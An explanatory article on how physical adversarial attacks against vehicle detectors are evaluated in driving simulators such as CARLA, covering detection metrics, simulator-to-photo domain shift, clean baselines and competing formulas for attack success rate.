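# Victim-model domain shift in driving simulators and its effect on reported attack success

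## How attacks on driving perception are tested in a simulator

An automated car relies on perception models, which are neural networks that turn camera images into a list of the vehicles, people and signs around it. A physical attack on such a model changes how something in the street looks, with a printed pattern or a coat of paint, so that the model misses an object or reports the wrong one. Researchers test many of these attacks in driving simulators. They put the pattern on a virtual vehicle, produce images of it and run an object detector on the images. They then report an attack success rate, which is roughly the share of images in which the detector fails to find the vehicle.

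The reported attack success rate should measure the attack, but it also depends on the victim model, which is the detector under attack and is usually trained on photographs. A rendered frame, an image produced by a simulator's graphics engine instead of a camera, differs from a photograph in ways that can make the detector miss objects even without an attack. Separating these misses from the ones the attack pattern causes is a measurement problem that starts with the detector's output.

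### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

For each image, a detector returns a set of predictions, each with a rectangular box, a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these predictions are usually produced. The network proposes many candidate boxes, each with a score for every class and an objectness score, which is how likely the box is to hold any object. The confidence score is the product of the objectness and class scores. The software discards every candidate below a fixed decision threshold, then removes duplicates among boxes that overlap heavily. If a car's best box scores 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, the car does not appear in the output.

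The standard measure of how well a surviving box fits the true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Evaluators usually count a box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. This cut-off is separate from the decision threshold and varies a little between papers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.45.

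Two ratios follow. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Both move with the decision threshold, since a lower threshold lets in more correct boxes and more false ones. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole range in one number. Take four frames with one car in each, and a detector that returns four boxes, here sorted by confidence (the figures are invented):

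| Confidence score | IoU with the true car | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 (a bus shelter) | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The first half of the recall range contributes 0.50 × 1.00, the next quarter contributes 0.25 × 0.75, and the last quarter contributes nothing because the detector never draws a box around the fourth car. The sum, 0.69, is the AP. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, so mAP equals AP in tests with a single class, as in many vehicle attacks.

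The detector misses the car in the last row of the table at a decision threshold of 0.5, so recall is 0.50, but AP still counts the box, which scored 0.40. Hugging Face's *Object Detection Leaderboard*, a guide to these metrics, warns against discarding low-scoring boxes before computing AP because doing so biases the result. In this example, discarding them would lower AP from 0.69 to 0.50 without any change in the detector.

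Cao and colleagues show images in which a patch splits the box around a pedestrian into several smaller ones, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. The mAP falls almost to zero and the attack counts as a success under the same rule, although boxes still cover the person. They argue that a car would probably still brake, so they count an attack as successful only when no predicted box overlaps the true one.

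### Patches and camouflage

An adversarial patch is a flat image optimised to disrupt a model when placed in a scene. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced the method against image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Its printed patch made classifiers report a class the attacker chose and ignore the rest of the scene. Attacks on driving perception more often try to hide an object from a detector. The attacker starts with an arbitrary pattern and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the detector's scores, varying scale, angle and lighting so that the patch also works in the physical world.

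Flat patches work poorly when the viewpoint changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, say this is why research has moved towards the surface texture of whole objects. Vehicle camouflage covers the body of a car with an adversarial pattern, so that some of the pattern faces the camera from any direction. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first such physical camouflage against vehicle detectors.

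Camouflage research also relies on simulators, because optimising a pattern over a curved body requires the vehicle's exact shape, the camera's settings and the lighting. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) points out that this information is typically available only in simulation. Camouflage tests have to view the vehicle from all sides, and usually from farther away too, so some frames show it small or at an awkward angle, and a detector may miss it in those frames regardless of the paint.

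### CARLA and the hopes of 2019

Much of this work uses CARLA (Car Learning to Act), an open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built on the video-game engine Unreal Engine 4. A server simulates and renders a town, while a Python client script sets the weather and light, controls the car and positions the cameras. The version they described in *CARLA* had two towns, 16 vehicle models and 18 combinations of weather and light.

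Dosovitskiy and colleagues argued for simulation because equipping and operating even one robotic car takes considerable money and staff, and because some situations, such as a child running out in front of the car, are too dangerous to stage. For attack research, the ability to repeat a scene exactly may be a greater advantage. A tester can render a car, repaint it and render it again from the same position under the same sunlight, which isn't possible in a real car park. CARLA also provides the exact bounding box of every vehicle and pedestrian, so testers get the true boxes at no extra cost and without labelling errors.

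*Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019), a short talk proposal, shows what researchers expected from simulator testing early on. The group, from Intel and Georgia Tech, had made stop signs that a detector mistook for other objects, and later a T-shirt that caused its wearer to be detected as a "bird". They had to design, print and physically test each pattern, and often start again. They hoped that CARLA would shorten this process and that its reproducible scenarios would let them measure how well attacks worked under varied conditions. They also hoped defenders could use it to try out other sensors, such as depth cameras.

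The early results were mixed. On a CARLA pedestrian, the T-shirt pattern still made the detector output "bird" with 98% confidence, but only from a limited set of camera positions and orientations. A pattern designed inside CARLA worked from further away, with 94% confidence. Both figures come from single images. The proposal gives no count of how often the detector found the same pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, a baseline careful readers would now expect.

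CARLA now exists in several versions. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) introduced a version on Unreal Engine 5.5, which its developers expected to coexist with the older one on 4.26 for the foreseeable future. For the older version, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced an NVIDIA model that restyles the simulator's output according to a text prompt. The victim models in two papers that both tested "in CARLA" may therefore have received quite different images.

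### One test run from start to finish

Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, first tested their victim model on a clean scene containing a plain black car. They rendered the car from 96 camera positions, with 24 evenly spaced angles at each of four distances (5, 8, 12 and 15 metres). The victim was Light-Head R-CNN, a detector pretrained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs. For each frame, they took the highest-scoring "car" box and counted a miss if its score was below 0.5. The victim detected the car in 91% of the frames. This is the clean baseline, the victim's performance with no attack present.

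Wu and colleagues then covered the car's bodywork, except for the windows and tyres, with a mosaic of coloured blocks. They had found the pattern by trying many variants and keeping those that lowered the detector's score. The search used only 16 views, all from 5 or 8 metres, so half of the test distances were new. They rendered the 96 views again and ran the same detector with the same threshold. It found the car in 39% of them, or about 37 frames, down from about 87. Random mosaics had already lowered the detection rate to 57% on average, so much of the fall came from covering the car in coloured blocks of any kind.

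Wu and colleagues call the share of detected frames "precision", but it is closer to what is usually called recall, since every frame contains the target car and the metric measures how often the detector finds it. Their definition also has no IoU condition, so a confident "car" box elsewhere in the frame would count as a detection. The success rate also depends on the formula used to calculate it. The victim missed 61% of the attacked frames, but it had missed 9% before any attack, and different formulas treat that 9% differently.

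The comparison only works if the pattern is the only difference between the clean and attacked frames. Wu and colleagues ensured this by having the engine render the texture on the car, while others add the pattern afterwards. In *ALLUDE*, a system for testing attacks under varied conditions, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) describe the common shortcut for patches. The simulator renders a plain coloured placeholder, and a script locates its corners and lays the patch over it. An error of a couple of pixels in locating the corners can change the patch's appearance considerably from one frame to the next, and the patch does not respond properly to the light in the scene. Phute and colleagues argue that the inconsistency between frames leads testers to overestimate the attack.

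### Where domain shift enters

Even if a tester carries out all these steps correctly, the resulting number can be misleading, because the victim's developers usually trained it on photographs and the tester runs it on rendered frames. The photographs come from COCO or from KITTI and Cityscapes, two collections of street scenes recorded from cars. This difference between training and test images is called domain shift. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review of how detectors behave under such shifts, reports that synthetic images differ from real ones in object appearance, surroundings, sensor characteristics, background complexity and scene composition. Synthetic images also tend to vary less in their fine detail, probably because their textures are more limited.

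Hofmeijer and colleagues mostly report on this gap in the opposite direction, from training on synthetic images to use on real ones. Losses in that direction can be large. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) compares versions of one detector, YOLO26m, on 500 real traffic images. The version pretrained on COCO reached a mean IoU of 0.799 with the true boxes, compared with 0.538 for the version trained on CARLA images. The same loss can't be assumed in a simulator test, because a detector trained on the variety of COCO may well handle a rendered street better than one trained on 4,748 CARLA images handles a real street. The 91% that Wu and colleagues measured on their black car suggests this too.

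But the 91% figure comes from one car, one detector and distances of up to 15 metres. Phute and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method, using objects from common COCO categories so that the detectors had the right labels. In 14 of the 100, the detector failed to find the object even without an attack. Fog, darkness or distance surely caused some of those failures, which would also occur with photographs, but the failures affect the success rate in the same way whatever their cause.

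The shift can distort a reported result in three ways. When the victim often misses the clean target, those misses recur in the attacked frames and count as successes. When the victim detects the clean target with a confidence score barely above the decision threshold, almost any repainting can push the score below it, so a weak pattern looks strong. When the tester fixes both problems by retraining the victim on simulator images, the success rate describes the retrained model, which may have different weaknesses from the photograph-trained detector that most readers have in mind.

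## Measuring the victim on clean rendered frames

Before designing any attack pattern, a tester can measure how often the victim misses the clean target by running the unmodified victim on clean frames from the exact test scenes and on comparable photographs. The tester then breaks both results down by distance, viewpoint and weather. The miss rate on the clean frames is the baseline for the attack's success rate. Comparing it with the miss rate on photographs helps show how much of that baseline comes from rendering, since a detector also misses some cars in real streets.

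*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. One that is more benign than reality produces false confidence, because failures that would occur on the road never appear. A simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that would not occur on the road. A victim model that struggles with rendered cars produces false alarms, which look like successful attacks in an attack paper.

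### Clean frames from the test scenes

The clean frames need the same car model, camera positions, weather and image resolution as the attacked ones, and the same detector weights and decision threshold. *R-PGA* (2026), a paper on vehicle camouflage, illustrates the coverage such a test needs. Its CARLA test set combines six weather and light settings, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera pitch angles from level to directly overhead, and 18 positions around the car. This makes 6 × 4 × 10 × 18 = 4,320 images for each paint scheme. The results include the car in its original paint, so a reader can see how each detector performed before any attack:

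| Detector | AP on clean CARLA frames (IoU of at least 0.5) |
|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.53 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.57 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.59 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.63 |
| PVT | 0.73 |
| YOLOX | 0.74 |
| DINO | 0.90 |
| GLIP | 0.94 |

The top six rows are common detectors pretrained on COCO. The paper calls the other two, DINO and GLIP, vision foundation models. GLIP's clean score of 0.94 suggests that nearly all the cars in these frames can be detected, and that faulty labels explain little of YOLOv3's low score of 0.53. The clean score therefore depends heavily on the choice of victim. *R-PGA* optimises its camouflage against YOLOv3, which has the lowest clean score of the eight.

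AP depends on false boxes as well as missed cars, and it does not depend on the decision threshold, so an AP of 0.53 does not mean that YOLOv3 missed 47% of the cars. A tester who plans to report a success rate also needs the clean detection rate at the chosen threshold. Saving the target's best confidence score in every frame at the same time takes no extra effort.

Several published figures resemble clean baselines but can't replace running the actual victim on the actual frames. In *R3ST*, Teglia, Melis Tonti and colleagues (2025) ran an unmodified YOLO11 detector on rendered road junctions and found good precision on cars and low precision on motorcycles, but they give no numbers for that run. Their published mAP of 0.989 comes from the same detector after fine-tuning on the renderings, so it is weak evidence of how a victim trained only on photographs would perform. *Accurate Localization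 of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* gives a figure for a CARLA-trained detector on real images, which can't serve as the baseline either.

### A matching set of photographs

*R-PGA* also tests its patterns on a photographed 1:24 scale model car. On the unpainted model, YOLOv3 reached an AP of 0.91, against 0.53 in CARLA. The difference may not be due to rendering alone, because the photographs cover a narrower range of conditions. They use only camera pitches of 30° and 60°, at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres, which correspond to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-sized car. The CARLA set includes overhead views, fog and distances of up to 20 metres. A fairer comparison would keep only the CARLA frames without fog at 30° and 60° and at 5 and 10 metres, which leaves 360 of the 4,320.

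Object size needs the most care. For illustration, suppose a detector finds 95% of large cars and 60% of small ones, in both photographs and rendered frames. If half the cars in the rendered frames are small, it finds 77.5% of all cars in them. If only a tenth of the cars in the photographs are small, it finds 91.5% of those. The detector appears 14 points worse on rendered frames, although it handles both kinds of image equally well. To avoid this, the tester can group targets by their pixel height after the detector resizes the image, then choose photographs with the same share of targets in each group.

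The detector's classes also have to match the classes being scored. COCO has labels for cars, buses and trucks but not for vans, which Teglia and colleagues score as a separate class. An unmodified COCO detector will therefore get every van wrong, even when it detects the vehicle. The tester should decide before the run which labels count as a correct detection, and apply the same rule to the photographs. The reference photographs should also be new to the victim, because a detector usually does better on its own training images, which would exaggerate the gap.

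### Distance, viewpoint and weather

An average over all frames can hide a condition in which the victim detects almost nothing. Breaking the results down by condition shows where the misses are, and comparing them with the same breakdown for the photographs helps to explain the misses. If detection drops at 20 metres in both sets, small targets are the likely reason, but if it drops only in the rendered frames, the simulator is the more likely cause.

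The number of frames limits how finely a tester can divide the results. The *R-PGA* test set has plenty of images for each single condition, with 720 per weather setting, 1,080 per distance and 432 per pitch angle. But each combination of weather, distance and pitch has only 18 images, so a single missed car changes the detection rate by almost six points. Grouping by distance and pitch alone is a reasonable compromise, with 108 images in each group. Photographs rarely cover the conditions this evenly, so the tester may have to use coarser groups such as near and far, or day and night.

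Some tests have too many combinations to run them all. Phute and colleagues had over 5,400 and chose 100 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the range of each variable. If the victim detects nothing in the clean run, the condition is indeterminate, and the formula for attack success has to account for it.

### Appearance, content and labels

If the victim scores low on clean rendered frames but does better on photographs, the cause may be the gap between simulated and real images. Researchers usually divide this gap into appearance, meaning how the same scene looks, and content. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) further separates appearance differences across the whole image, such as lighting, from differences in how individual objects look. CARLA's appearance gap has partly economic causes. Pasios and Nikolaidis (2025), in *CARLA2Real*, point out that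 open-source simulators rely on cheap, lower-quality 3D models and often on older engines without real-time ray tracing, which computes realistic light and reflections.

The content gap concerns what is in the scene, including where objects stand, how large they are and how often each kind occurs. The border between content and appearance is blurred. Teglia and colleagues suspect that the poor results on motorcycles came from a crude mesh, the surface of the virtual model. *CARE* would probably class this as appearance, while Pasios and Nikolaidis count an object's geometry as content. For a tester, the useful distinction is whether better graphics would help. A detector trained on COCO may well miss a real car seen from directly overhead, as well as a rendered one, because that view is unusual in everyday photographs, and better lighting would not help.

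Labels are a third, easily overlooked cause. A simulator stores the position of every object, including those no camera can see. According to *nuCarla* (2025), a CARLA dataset in the format of a real one, labelling every object would produce many false labels. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) calls them "ghost boxes". If a frame has ten labelled cars, four of them behind a building, and the detector finds five of the six visible ones, its recall is 0.50 against the raw labels and 0.83 after the tester removes the hidden cars' labels.

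Both papers solve the problem with segmentation cameras, virtual cameras that colour each pixel according to what it belongs to. The *nuCarla* version sits at the same position as the normal camera and gives every object its own colour, so the software can keep only the objects that appear in the image. *Causal Scene BERT* (2022) also keeps a CARLA label only if the box is at least 30 pixels high, the object is no more than 250 metres away and at least 20% of it is visible. The paper calls these rules "not airtight" but reports that they gave more reliable labels than the usual method.

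Partly hidden cars cause a subtler error. Suppose a wall hides the front of a car, and the simulator's box covers the car's full length of 100 pixels while the detector's box covers only the visible 45. If the boxes have the same height and vertical position, the IoU is 0.45. The car counts as missed at the usual cut-off of 0.5, although the detector found all of the visible part. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) describes a related mismatch for lidar (laser scanning). CARLA's boxes keep their full size however much of the vehicle is visible, so the paper also tests shrunken boxes.

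The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), another lidar paper, the simulated boxes were tighter than those drawn by human annotators, the simulated streets had no walking pedestrians, and the simulated vehicles were smaller than real ones. Its detectors were trained on simulated data and tested on real scans, the reverse of a typical attack test. Still, correcting the data raised the score more than any change to the detector did, a good reason to check content and labels before attributing a problem to the graphics.

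The easiest check is to filter the labels and rescore the saved predictions, without rerunning the detector. The tester can then restrict the comparison to vehicle types and viewpoints that the photographs also contain. Most of the remaining difference in scores is probably due to appearance. Many attack tests follow a single car in full view, which avoids most of the label problem, but the problem returns when testers compute AP over all vehicles in a busy street.

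### The same scene, real and rendered

Even carefully matched photographs show different streets and cars from the rendered frames, so some researchers have rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator to give each real image a synthetic partner. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016) introduced Virtual KITTI, a set of such copies of KITTI drives. The accuracy of two vehicle-tracking systems differed by less than 0.5% on average between the real and virtual versions. The paper attributes most of the remaining gap to human annotators, who had treated heavily hidden vehicles inconsistently.

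The underlying detector had similar F1 scores on photographs and virtual frames because higher precision on the virtual frames offset lower recall. An attack success rate counts only misses, so a victim with a similar F1 score on both can still start an attack test with more misses on virtual frames than it would have on photographs.

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, ran a COCO-trained YOLOv3 on 1,064 pairs of images from the same two datasets. They measured how far its boxes were from the true ones, giving more weight to errors that covered a larger area. Both the box errors and the confidence scores differed significantly between the rendered frames and the photographs. The two papers used different detectors and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but a small gap in tracking accuracy evidently does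 not guarantee a small gap in box errors or confidence.

The largest gaps come from 3D detectors, which estimate an object's position, size and orientation in space rather than a flat box on the image. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, used a digital twin, a simulator model of two real districts in South Korea. They used satellite positioning to place recorded drives in the twin, replaced each recorded vehicle with the most similar one in the simulator's library, and estimated where the sensors had been. They then ran detectors trained on real images from these districts on the recorded and simulated versions of each scene.

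Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, instead used neural rendering, in which a neural network learns a scene from recorded images and then produces views of it without hand-made 3D models. They tested on 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and compared held-out photographs with renderings from the same viewpoints. The table gives mAP in per cent for the models without adaptation.

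| Study | Detector | Real images | Rendered images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 48% |
| Lim and colleagues | DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 58% |
| Lim and colleagues | PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 51% |
| Lindström and colleagues | FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 42% |
| Lindström and colleagues | PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 52% |
| Lindström and colleagues | BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76% |

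PETR and BEVFormer scored almost the same on the real nuScenes images, but on the renderings PETR lost nearly half its mAP and BEVFormer lost about a quarter. A good score on real images is therefore a poor guide to how well a victim model will perform on simulator images.

The figures from the digital twin overstate the effect of rendering. Lim and colleagues scored the predictions against the labels of the original recording, but the rebuilt vehicles were not exactly where the real ones had been. The corners of their boxes were off by 0.57 metres on average, and in the camera view the real and simulated boxes overlapped with an IoU of only about 0.60. A detector could therefore locate a simulated car perfectly and still get a lower score. Ordinary attack tests avoid this problem because their labels come from the same simulator as their frames.

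These losses also do not carry over directly to the 2D detectors used in most camouflage tests. A 3D detector has to estimate depth from the image, and if an unfamiliar texture makes it place a car several metres too far away, the scoring counts both a missed car and a false detection. A 2D detector could still draw an accurate box around the same car, so the gap for 2D victims may be smaller. However, the clean CARLA scores of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN suggest that it can still be substantial.

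### Detection agreement

A detector can get the same score on photographs and renderings of a scene while finding different objects in each. For example, if a street has ten cars and the detector finds cars 1 to 7 in the photographs and cars 4 to 10 in the renderings, recall is 0.7 both times, but the detector finds only four of the cars in both versions.

Lindström and colleagues measure this overlap with what they call detection agreement. They score the detections on the rendered images as if the detections on the real images were the correct answers, then swap the roles and average the two scores. They use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), half of which is mAP and the other half of which reflects errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. A detection must lie within 2 metres of its counterpart to count as a match. Agreement between real and rendered images was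 76.6% for BEVFormer, 55.4% for PETR and 46.3% for FCOS3D.

Agreement fell with distance for all three detectors, and also when Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual camera sideways from the recorded route. Even after they had fine-tuned the models to tolerate rendered images, a shift of 2 metres lowered BEVFormer's agreement from 77.4% to 59.5% and FCOS3D's from 61.6% to 39.7%. No photographs exist from the shifted positions, so part of the fall may reflect the new view, in which different objects may be hidden. The result matters for testing camouflage in neural renderings, because the camera has to circle the car and soon moves away from the recorded viewpoints.

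A simpler version is enough for a 2D detector and one target car. For each pair of images, the tester records whether the victim detects the car in the photograph and in the rendering, then counts the pairs with the same outcome. If agreement is low, a breakdown of attack success by viewpoint is hard to trust, since the victim may be weak at a viewpoint in the simulator but not in photographs.

### Translating frames towards realism

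If appearance causes much of the gap, making the frames look more like photographs should reduce it. Image translation does this with a neural network that restyles each frame and is meant to leave the scene unchanged. Lim and colleagues trained such a network on pairs of real and simulated images from their two districts. On the translated frames, mAP rose from 24.8 to 32.0 for FCOS3D, from 30.8 to 37.0 for DETR3D and from 31.1 to 35.5 for PETR. This recovered about a quarter of the original loss for FCOS3D and DETR3D, and 15% for PETR. Translation could not correct the misplaced vehicles, so it may have closed a larger share of the gap caused by appearance. However, CARLA's towns are fictional, so a CARLA tester has no photographs of them to train on.

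The results for a 2D detector are mixed. Lambertenghi and Stocco tried two translation methods, each at three stages of training. Only the most fully trained CycleGAN brought YOLOv3's box errors to a level statistically indistinguishable from those on photographs. None of the six versions brought the confidence scores closer to their values on photographs. This is discouraging for attack tests, because clean scores close to the threshold cause trouble.

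CARLA users can try the plug-in by Pasios and Nikolaidis, which restyles frames to resemble Cityscapes, KITTI or a third street dataset at about 13 frames per second. It uses the engine's own data on geometry, materials and lighting, which helps prevent visual errors. Its developers tested how closely the image features matched real ones and how well models trained on the translated images performed. In *NeuralSRender*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026) report that training on translated simulator video instead of raw renderings raised a detector's AP on real images from 35.1% to 40.6%. These results are useful to people who train detectors on synthetic data, but an attack tester cannot infer from them how a detector trained on photographs will perform on translated frames.

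Translation also sometimes changes more than the style of the test images. Lambertenghi and Stocco list colours that bleed into each other, objects that vanish or appear from nowhere, and wrong textures. Pasios and Nikolaidis mention trees in the sky, and warn that the simulator's labels then no longer match the image. The damage may be worst far from the camera, where detection is already hard. In *RealityBridge*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that distant parts of difficult scenes occasionally changed shape slightly, and added a training step to counter this.

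Wrong textures are a particular problem here because the attack is itself a texture. *RealityBridge* gives vehicles and other foreground objects extra weight in training because they usually need the most restoration, and a camouflage pattern covers that same part of the image. If the attack success rate falls after translation, the victim may have performed better on realistic frames, or the translation network may have smoothed the pattern away. Cityscapes contains only daylight images in good weather, so a network that imitates it may also brighten dark or foggy frames and make the results for each condition unreliable.

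A tester who uses translation should treat the result as a new test with its own clean baseline. The clean and attacked frames need the same translation network and settings, including the random seed if there is one. The tester should also keep the raw frames, report the victim's clean detection rate on the raw and translated frames, and compare the painted surface before and after translation.

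## Choosing the formula for attack success

The tester runs the victim model on every test frame with and without the attack, and usually summarizes the two outcomes per frame as one number. Researchers calculate that number in at least four ways. The results agree when the victim detects the target in every clean frame, but they can differ by tens of percentage points on the same data when it misses the target in many clean frames.

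### Four formulas

Suppose a tester renders 100 pairs of clean and attacked frames (the figures are invented). The victim detects the car in 60 of the clean frames. Under attack it still detects the car in 24 of those 60, and it also detects it in 6 of the 40 frames where it missed the clean car. Each pair falls into one of four groups:

| | Detected under attack | Missed under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
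| Detected when clean | 24 (kept) | 36 (lost) | 60 |
| Missed when clean | 6 (gained) | 34 (never detected) | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The formulas combine these counts as follows:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | (lost + never detected) / all frames | 70/100 = 70% |
| Conditional success rate | lost / (kept + lost) | 36/60 = 60% |
| Relative drop | (lost − gained) / (kept + lost) | 30/60 = 50% |
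| Absolute drop | (lost − gained) / all frames | 30/100 = 30 points |

Three of the measures can be calculated from the two detection rates alone. If C is the clean rate (0.60) and A is the rate under attack (0.30), the raw success rate is 1 − A, the absolute drop is C − A and the relative drop is 1 − A/C. The conditional rate also depends on which frames lost their detections under attack, so the tester has to match each attacked frame with its clean counterpart.

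The raw rate exceeds the absolute drop by 1 − C, the share of clean frames in which the victim missed the car. The two therefore agree only when C is 1. No frame can then be "gained" or "never detected", and all four formulas reduce to lost frames divided by all frames. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) lowered a detector's mAP from 100% to 6.9% in *UNDREAM*, a forerunner of the ALLUDE system. Because the clean score was perfect, the absolute and relative drops are both 93.1, so readers don't need to know which one is reported.

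"Attack success rate" can mean several of these measures, so readers may need to ask which one a paper uses. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) uses the term for the raw rate, which divides undetected cars by all cars, and *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) does the same with video frames. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on vehicle camouflage, defines it as a conditional rate that counts only vehicles detected before the attack. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the relative drop. Wu and colleagues avoid the term and report the absolute drop next to each detection rate.

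### Weak and strong victims

Suppose the tester runs the same 100 pairs through a stronger victim model. The model detects the car in 95 of the clean frames. Under attack, it still detects the car in 38 of those 95 pairs, and in none of the 5 pairs where it missed the car in the clean frame.

| Measure | Weaker victim (60 detected clean) | Stronger victim (95 detected clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 70% | 62% |
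| Conditional success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Relative drop | 50% | 60% |
| Absolute drop | 30 points | 57 points |

The attack removes the same share of each victim's clean detections, but the raw rate makes the weaker victim look easier to attack. An attack that changes nothing would have a raw success rate of 40% against the weaker victim and 5% against the stronger one, while the other three measures would be zero for both.

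Baselines this low also occur outside simulators. In the stop-sign tests of *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), the detector found the sign in only 30% of the clean photographs, largely because many of the signs were far away. An attack with no effect would have had a raw success rate of 70%. The paper compared detection rates on attacked and original images taken in the same setting, an early version of the relative drop. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch* filmed a car from four metres away. A detector trained on photographs probably finds nearly every clean car at that distance, so the raw rate is much less misleading in a test like this.

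The choice of formula matters a great deal in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Liang, Luo and Yuan put patches on people in photographs and tested both detectors and vision-language models, which return a box in response to a text prompt. Their conditional rate counts only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size. InternVL3-2B did so in 305 of 999 street photographs, and the adversarial patch then defeated it in 35.4% of those, leaving about 197 detections. If the adversarial patch made none of the other people detectable, the raw success rate over all 999 photographs would be 80%.

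The absolute drop has the opposite bias, because an attack cannot remove detections that the victim never made. An attack that hid the car in every frame would score 60 points against the weaker victim and 95 against the stronger one. Liang and colleagues reject subtraction for a similar reason. If the grey patch alone causes many failures, subtracting those failures can understate the effect of the adversarial pattern.

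Dividing by the clean rate removes this ceiling. The relative drop differs from the conditional rate only through the gained frames, which here account for 6/60, or 10 points. The relative drop also does not require matched pairs. A simulator produces these easily, but *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that perfectly paired images are hard to obtain when filming real vehicles from the air. The paper therefore uses a ratio of detection scores with and without the printed patch for its physical tests. Comparing a simulator result with a physical one may require a relative measure for both.

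If a paper gives only the clean and attacked detection rates, a reader can still calculate limits for the conditional rate. In the CARLA test by Wu and colleagues, detections fell from about 87 of 96 frames to about 37, an absolute drop of 52 points and a relative drop of 57%. The victim missed the clean car in nine frames, so there could be zero to nine gained frames, which puts the conditional rate between 57% and 68%. The range is wider when the baseline is poorer, and for the weaker victim in the invented example it runs from 50% to 100%.

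The limits can also reveal a mismatch between published figures. In *FCA*, YOLOv5 correctly detected 92.07% of the clean vehicles and 32.07% of the camouflaged ones. If the same images and detection rule applied throughout, the conditional rate would be between 65% and 74%, but Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 87.67% for this detector. The detection rates and the attack success rate must therefore come from different images or different rules for counting a detection.

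The conditional rate is the best single number for a simulator test with matched pairs. An attack with no effect scores zero and one that always works scores 100%, however strong the victim is. The clean detection rate should still appear next to it, because the victim can fail in whole test conditions even without an attack.

### Indeterminate conditions in ALLUDE

Phute and colleagues found no clean detection in 14 of 100 conditions, which raises the same problem on a larger scale. Their system, ALLUDE, combines a recent version of Unreal Engine with Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer that can calculate how a small change to any point of a texture would change the image. In each step, Mitsuba renders frames with the current texture and the detector processes them. The software then works backwards from the detector's output to find which changes to the texture would weaken the detection.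 The updated texture goes back onto the object in Unreal Engine, which renders it with the scene's own light and weather.

The study covers ten objects, each in its own scene, with nine weather and light settings, five camera paths, four optimisation methods and three detectors. A condition is one combination of these settings, filmed in 48 to 120 frames. The sample of 100 conditions includes ten for each object. Phute and colleagues optimised a new texture for each condition and tested it under the same condition.

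They call an attack successful if it brings the mAP for the target's class below 0.5, and a condition indeterminate if the clean mAP is exactly 0. After excluding the 14 indeterminate conditions, they count 40 successes among the other 86. The overall rate depends on what the tester does with those 14:

| Treatment of the 14 indeterminate conditions | Successes / conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
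| Exclude them | 40/86 | 46.5% |
| Count them as successes | 54/100 | 54% |
| Count them as failures | 40/100 | 40% |

Counting the excluded conditions as successes is the condition-level equivalent of the raw rate, and it credits the attack with missed detections it did not cause. Counting them as failures is also unjustified, since nobody knows whether the attack would have worked if the victim had detected the clean object. The two counts are still useful as limits. If the victim had detected the clean object in all 100 conditions, the success rate would have been between 40% and 54%. The 46.5% rate is a fair summary if the attack would have succeeded about as often in the excluded conditions as in the others.

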